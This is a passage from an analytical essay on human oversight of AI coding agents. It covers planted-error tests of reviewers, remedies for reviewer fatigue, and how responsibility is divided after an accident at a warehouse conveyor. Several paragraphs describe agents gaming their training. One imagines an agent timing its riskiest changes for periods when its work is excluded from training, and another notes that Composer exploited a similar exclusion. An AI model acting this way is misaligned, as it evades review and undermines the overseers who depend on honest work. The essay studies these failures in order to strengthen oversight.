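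The tests can also change the behaviour they measure. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and planting extra targets makes them more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls on a screen, where only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. The students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens when the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that each contained a T and pointed out that T afterwards.

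When people had to look for both T and O, the benefit was mainly limited to the letter that appeared more often in the extra screens. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at items resembling that letter but did not inspect more items in total. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees planted errors in date calculations may get better at finding those errors but not others. The reviewer's score would then rise faster than their overall ability to catch errors. Varying the planted errors reduces this problem, and the outsiders' review can expose it.

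Test results can also depend on who runs the tests. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested its screeners. Its report, *Aviation Security*, says that TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at seven of ten airports said they struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The gap between local and contractor results shrank after headquarters discussed the results with the airports.

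A simpler problem was that some airports were not using the planted images. New X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so the agency switched it off for long periods. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports submitted no results, and the agency had no process for checking whether airports had submitted them. GAO later reported that in October 2016 the agency issued new procedures for collecting the data.

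### Inattention, lost skill and shifted standards

To find out why the reviewer scored low, the assessor can retest them on the 40 planted errors they missed. The assessor mixes these with some sound changes and gives the reviewer plenty of time on a day when they are rested. If the reviewer now catches 24, they had the skill to find those errors and were probably not paying enough attention before. Some may be easier to find the second time because the code is familiar, so the assessor should also include a few new changes with equivalent faults.

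For each of the other 16, the assessor points to the faulty lines and asks what the program will do if, say, a customer uploads an empty file. If the reviewer gets ten of these wrong, those ten are failures of skill or knowledge. The baseline shows whether the reviewer has lost the skill or never had it.

For the last six, the reviewer correctly predicts that the program will crash but would accept the change anyway. If they rejected similar changes at the baseline, their standard has shifted. It is not necessarily worse, since customers may never upload empty files. The assessor can check the new standard against customers' reports and the judgement of colleagues who do not use the agent.

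A reviewer can be inattentive without being tired. If the agent improves and bad changes become rare, the reviewer may miss more of them because they no longer expect any, and rest would do little to help. Passi and Singh similarly warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
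| Tiredness | Breaks, rotation and a lighter load | Tests on airport screeners, with mixed results |
| Faults too rare for the reviewer to expect | Planted errors | Laboratory searches, with a benefit mainly for similar targets |
| Lost skill | Regular practice without the AI | Indirect |
| Shifted standards | Fresh overseers and a written standard | None specific to AI oversight |
| A personal interest in approval | Separating the user from the overseer | Indirect |
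| Careless approvals that reward the agent | Keeping them out of training | None specific to AI oversight |

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, but the limit may be stricter than necessary. Buser reports a laboratory experiment in which screeners worked for an hour, with or without a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. The breaks did not affect performance. In a four-month field study, the share of threats that screeners caught fell over a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes another airport study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Radiologists reading mammograms mostly improved as a session went on, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, perhaps partly because they could take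 as long as they liked over each image.

Code reviewers can usually set their own pace too, so reducing their workload may help more than scheduling breaks. But all this evidence concerns changes within a session, so it does not show that a holiday would restore a reviewer whose reviewing had worsened over a year.

Practice without the AI is meant to preserve the skills that oversight requires, and programming skill seems to be one of them. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners dealt with 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers with 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that programming skill is worth maintaining, but the study did not test whether practising without the agent helps.

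Feedback may also help. Participants saw how their first three solutions did before starting the next three, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice could also explain the rise. Any extra alertness may be brief. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a flawless task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

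If the user and the overseer are different people, the person who needs the code finished does not also decide whether it is good enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation to guard against self-interest, one of the threats that auditors' rules address. The ICO also wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions. The airport tests give separation some indirect support, since screeners appeared to do better when their own airport ran the test.

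A new overseer has not had a year to adopt the agent's taste, but they also know less about the program and may like confident summaries as much as anyone. The company could have the new and regular overseers judge the same sample separately, then discuss their disagreements. Comparing both sets of judgments with a standard the company wrote before it began using the agent would show which overseer departs from that standard.

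Careless approvals do further harm if developers train on them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an agent trained on systematically flawed human supervision will make errors that later human review is unlikely to catch. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to audit approvals before relying on them, using independent measures of oversight.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of good changes all day, but planted errors show that they accept 20% of bad changes in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. If each acceptance earns a reward of 1 and the work is split evenly between morning and afternoon, training on every verdict rewards good changes by an average of 0.45 more than bad ones (0.95 − 0.50). Training only on the morning's verdicts raises that difference to 0.75 (0.95 − 0.20).

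The developers should drop the afternoon's rejections too. If they dropped only the approvals, every good change left in the afternoon's data would count as a failure. They also need to watch how the agent responds, because an agent that could tell when its work would not count might learn to save its riskiest changes for the afternoon. Composer learned to exploit a similar exclusion when Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls.

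### The costs of monitoring

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to evaluate staff. This already happens to baggage screeners. European rules require extra training for those who score too low on planted images, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. A company could limit the harm by telling reviewers that it plants errors, keeping the results from their managers, and first responding to a low score by reducing the reviewer's workload. But the results may go unused if no one with authority sees them.

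A measure also becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors can earn it by rejecting almost everything. Basing the bonus on d′ makes this less rewarding, because wrongful rejections lower d′. Review time is even easier to manipulate, since a reviewer can leave a change open without reading it.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. The screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, and the data could not separate the two. In code, reviewers can also look for clues such as a fault that does not match the agent's usual style or a change that no customer asked for. Having another copy of the agent write the faulty version would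 remove some of these clues.

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from well-disguised tests. Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing was planted. Similarly, a reviewer who flags a suspicious change and learns that it was not a test could wrongly assume that the change is safe.

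## Who is responsible for what the pair does

Suppose the coding agent changes the software that runs a warehouse's conveyor belt. If a safety sensor sends no reading, the new code treats the belt as clear and starts it. The agent's summary is confident and the tests pass. The reviewer, whose verdicts by now depend more on the agent's presentation than on the quality of the code, accepts the change. A month later the sensor fails, the belt starts, and a worker loses a finger. Three months before the accident, the employer had tested the reviewer with 50 planted errors, learned that the reviewer missed 40, and done nothing.

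People usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen. Four candidates meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Could have rejected the change | Did not see the fault, and may not have known how many others they were missing |
| Employer | Set the workload and could have added a second reviewer | Had the test results |
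| Developer | Chose to reward acceptance and could retrain the agent | Could foresee that training would favour faults reviewers miss, but not this particular fault |
| The pair | Produced and approved the change | Perhaps nothing beyond what the reviewer and the agent each knew |

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. He explains that we normally hold the operator responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, because the manual lets the operator predict and so control it. If the machine departs from the manual, we hold the manufacturer responsible. A machine that learns while in use fits neither case. In one of his examples, an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the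 missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody operated it badly.

He thinks adding a supervisor does not always help, because people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or works too fast for them to follow.

The reward loop gives both sides an excuse of this kind. The developer can say that the agent picked up its habits from reviewers' verdicts, the reviewer can say that the agent had learned to make mistakes reviewers could not see, and both may be right.

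But unpredictability only partly excuses the developer. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would mishandle a missing sensor reading, but a developer can predict that training on approval will favour whatever faults reviewers overlook, because this follows from how the training works. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of the dangers. His argument is also strongest for machines that never stop learning. A developer can test a frozen coding agent before release, but has less time to do so if a new version comes out every few hours.

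### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. She found that responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. The reviewer is in this position because the log of the conveyor change contains their name and their click on "accept".

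Experiments suggest that onlookers do judge this way. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, which compared people riding in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis after identical accidents. Neither group had any control over the vehicle, but participants held the people in driverless cars more responsible. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Giving a system a nominal overseer may therefore lead people to blame that person more without giving them any more control.

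Blaming one party can also reduce how much people blame another. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found this in the last of its three studies, which had 628 participants in total, whether the other party was a person or a machine. A company that emphasises its reviewer's carelessness may be blamed less for the same reason. All these participants judged invented cases, and their answers are evidence of whom people blame, not of who deserves blame.

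Some reviewers deserve blame. If a retest shows that the reviewer can spot a mishandled sensor reading when rested and unhurried, they had the skill to prevent the accident. How much blame they deserve then depends partly on whether they chose to skim or had 60 changes to clear by five o'clock.

### Supervisors who must answer

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars and military robots have a limited kind of agency, but argues that they exercise it in collaboration with people who supervise them and can stop them. He concludes that these people are responsible, just as we hold an adult responsible for a burglary when they bring a child along to help.

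Nyholm's account focuses on who actually supervises the agent. The reviewer can reject a change, but only the developer can see how the agent behaves across thousands of users and retrain it. Both may therefore be supervisors, and the developer may be the more important one. The account is less helpful about the reviewer, whose supervision had become mostly nominal by the time of the accident.

Baum and colleagues think AI agents leave us with too many responsible parties rather than too few. They distinguish being answerable for a harm, which means owing an explanation to those affected, from being to blame for it. Someone who is answerable can offer a justification, which denies that they did wrong, or an excuse, which admits a fault but gives a reason not to blame them. Blame is appropriate only if neither succeeds.

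Answerability in this sense does not require fault. Kiener argues that people can owe an explanation even for a harm they had no chance to foresee, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. An employer who puts a reviewer in charge of software for machinery can take such precautions every day, even if nobody imagines this particular sensor failing.

Baum and colleagues also deny that holding one party more responsible leaves less responsibility for the others. If the person in charge set reasonable rules but the agent's design prevented it from following them, both that person and the developer owe an explanation, and neither explanation makes the other unnecessary. The injured worker could demand an explanation from the reviewer, the employer and the developer, and the practical difficulty is deciding whom to ask first.

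This sort of responsibility is modest. The worker could receive three good explanations and still have medical bills to pay, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate matter. Their analysis also covers only one person in charge of one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it can apply to several people who share oversight, which is the usual arrangement in a company.

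### When an AI changes what a person can do

The reviewer's capacity for responsible action may have changed during the year. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, consider devices that become part of how a person thinks. They use three conditions for moral agency: a person must be able to choose freely, use moral reasons to work out what they ought to do, and act on the result.

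Their examples are hypothetical. Riku cannot read other people's emotions, so he often doesn't notice when he has upset someone. With a helmet that detects emotions, he can notice, and he becomes responsible for behaviour that was previously excused. Reko, by contrast, lets an assistant plan his day until its choices have replaced his own. Jari's memory aid sometimes gives him false memories, and he reasons carefully from the resulting false beliefs.

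Like Riku's helmet, an accurate summary could reveal a risk the reviewer would have missed and leave them with less excuse for accepting it. The absorbed reviewer is more like Jari, because they judged the conveyor change using the agent's misleading account. Telakivi and colleagues add that responsibility depends on whether the person chose to use the device and knew the risks. Jari bought his device, whereas the reviewer's employer may have required them to use the agent. The reviewer also might not regain their lost ability by giving up the agent, a problem Telakivi and colleagues warn about for any device that people rely on heavily.

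They distinguish an extended agent, which is one person with a device built into their thinking, from a collective agent, which is made up of two parties. On their account, a device can extend a person only if it does not act autonomously. A coding agent that plans and carries out its own work is too independent, though a tool that only summarises changes might qualify.

Telakivi and colleagues are inclined to count the helmet as part of Riku, because it helps make him a moral agent, but to treat Reko's assistant as something outside Reko that gets in his way. This is intuitive, but it means deciding what belongs to a person partly by what makes them responsible. If an assessor then used that boundary to prove the reviewer responsible, the argument would be circular.

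### Blaming the pair

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), give three conditions for holding a group responsible in its own right. The group must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand the options and get the evidence needed to judge them, and have the control required to choose between them. It must also be an agent, which a human overseer and an AI together might not be.

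Whether to release code that starts heavy machinery is a significant choice. The pair had some control over it, since the agent had to write the code and the reviewer had to accept it. At the start of the year the reviewer rejected 80% of bad changes, so the pair could usually tell which code was dangerous, but it had largely lost this ability by the time of the accident. The absorption that led to the injury therefore also makes the pair less fit to take responsibility for it.

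The employer meets the conditions much better. It is an organised group with managers, policies and money, it had the test results, and it could have acted on them.

Even if the pair did qualify, blaming it might achieve little. It has no money of its own, so someone else would have to pay any fine. The agent cannot suffer punishment, and though retraining may correct it, the developer has to do that. Punishment would therefore fall on the reviewer, who had the least power to change the arrangement, and might teach the next reviewer to reject everything. List and Pettit point out that blaming a group can encourage its members to organise it better. This works for a company whose directors can change its procedures, but it would not work for a reviewer and an agent who cannot change the workload or the reward.

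Calling the pair one agent would not excuse the people in it or those who set it up. A court can fine a bank for fraud and also convict the employee who forged the documents. List and Pettit allow that individuals may be responsible for designing a group's procedures, for their part as members, or for carrying out what the group decides. In the conveyor case, the developer designed the reward, the employer designed the review process, and the reviewer carried out the approval.

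Absorption matters more to the reviewer's own defence than whether the pair is one agent. A reviewer in a well-run pair might have full control over each verdict even as part of a larger agent, while an absorbed reviewer might have a partial excuse even if the pair is not one agent.

### Tracing responsibility back

A drunk driver who is unable to brake in time is still responsible for having got into the car. Similarly, responsibility for what the pair does can come from decisions made before the reviewer clicked "accept". Baum and colleagues draw on a theory of meaningful human control that requires at least one person involved in designing or operating a system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take responsibility for it.

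The employer's inaction is the clearest earlier failure. By the calculation above, a colleague who judged the accepted changes separately could have cut the bad changes that got through from 8% of all changes to 1.6%. Once the employer had the test results, it was choosing to let through about 64 extra bad changes a month, if the agent submits 1,000, to save a colleague's wages.

The developer's responsibility depends on what it knew and could have done. If it rewarded the agent when reviewers accepted its code, without checking whether that code worked, it designed the loop that produced the agent's habits. It is less responsible if it ran such checks and warned customers that reviewers tend to miss faults on rare inputs.

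The reviewer may also have had an earlier chance to act. If they realised that they had stopped reading the code, they could have told a manager. They had no such chance if their standards shifted without their noticing, which is one reason to find out which change took place before assigning blame.

### Estimating the reviewer's causal share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a person and a machine do together. Let *X* be the person's choice and *Y* the machine's recommendation. If the person has the final say, their share is

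*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = (*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)) / *H*(*X*).

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once we know the recommendation, and *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the uncertainty about the two together. The share is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the choice and 1 if it makes no difference. (A later paper by Douer and Meyer misprints the numerator on the right, with *H*(*X*) where *H*(*Y*) should be.)

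Suppose the agent labels half of its changes "ready" and half "uncertain". At first the reviewer accepts 70% of the ready changes and 30% of the uncertain ones. They accept half of all changes, so *H*(*X*) and *H*(*Y*) are both 1 bit. For either label, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

*H*(*X*, *Y*) is therefore 1.88 bits, and the reviewer's share is (1.88 − 1)/1, or 88%. A year later, the reviewer accepts 98% of the ready changes and 2% of the uncertain ones, which leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty and reduces their share to 14%.

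The share does not measure how good the choices are. A reviewer who ignored the agent and tossed a coin would score 100%. A low share also does not prove absorption, because if the reviewer and the agent both judged every change perfectly, they would always agree, and the reviewer would score 0 despite having checked everything.

The choice of *Y* also matters. In the earlier examples, the agent submits only changes it rates as good, so its recommendation never varies. If *Y* were that recommendation, even a reviewer who usually copies the agent would get a share of 100%. Douer and Meyer's general formula avoids this by using all the information the machine gathers and produces, which for a coding agent would include the summary and the test results.

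The model also assumes that the behaviour of the person and the machine stays constant. If a reviewer's behaviour changes over a year, the assessor has to calculate the share separately for each period.

### What people think they contributed

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tests the model's predictions with real people. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, identifying defective items by the length of a rectangle while a red or green light showed an automatic system's classification. The experimenters made the task easy or hard, and each student used both an accurate and a less accurate system. Accuracy here is d′, the discrimination score used earlier to test the reviewer. The model calculates the share of responsibility for a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the system is.

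| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Model's share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except when a student who was a weak judge had a strong system. These students overestimated their own ability and overruled the light too often. Their combined d′ was 2.0, so they would have done better to obey the light every time.

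The students also rated their own contribution. After rescaling, these ratings came close to the measured shares, so weak judges with a strong system knew roughly how much they were contributing, even though it was more than they should have according to the model. But the ratings depended most on how good the students thought the system was. A coding agent that only seems competent might therefore make a reviewer feel less responsible.

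In a second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 used two equally accurate systems. One was set to put a much higher priority on catching defects, so it raised far more false alarms. The students' measured share of responsibility was 85% with that system and 43% with the one that matched their priorities. A reviewer who knows that training rewarded the agent for getting its work accepted has a similar reason to rely on it less.

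These students got immediate feedback on every item, which reviewers seldom do. Reviewers may be much worse at estimating their own contribution.

### Causal share and blame

A lifeguard who sleeps through a shift is at fault because they contribute nothing to what happens in the pool. The reviewer's 14% can likewise count against them if they could have checked and didn't bother, but it can excuse them if the workload or the agent's presentation made a real check impossible. For this reason, Douer and Meyer distinguish the duties of a role from a person's causal contribution. They warn that an organisation can give someone a duty to oversee a system that they have little power to influence, and then hold them liable when it fails.

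Their measure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot determine anyone's part in a single accident. They describe another model that can. It gives each party a causal responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that party's choice to decide the outcome. Rejecting the conveyor change would have prevented the accident with nothing else different, so *N* is 0 and the reviewer's responsibility is 1. If three reviewers had voted and all had accepted, one of the others would have had to vote differently for any one reviewer's vote to decide the outcome, so *N* would be 1 and each reviewer's responsibility would be ½.

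The same reviewer can therefore have a share of 14% over the year and a score of 1 for this accident. Neither number reflects what the reviewer knew, what they could reasonably have done, or who put them in that position.

### The law on people who only nominally decide

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Douer and Meyer point out that an organisation can appear to comply by having a person approve whatever the system recommends.

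Courts and legislators have begun to close this loophole. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit agency's automatic score can itself count as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. An absorbed overseer's sign-off on a loan refusal might not count as meaningful involvement, and the applicant would then have rights to an explanation and to human intervention.

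These rules concern decisions about individuals, so they would not help the injured warehouse worker, who would rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. Since January 2026, a California statute has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault. In the EU, a revised product liability directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

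In August 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between an inattentive overseer and a manufacturer. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert. In 2019, the driver reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a young woman standing beside it. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal.
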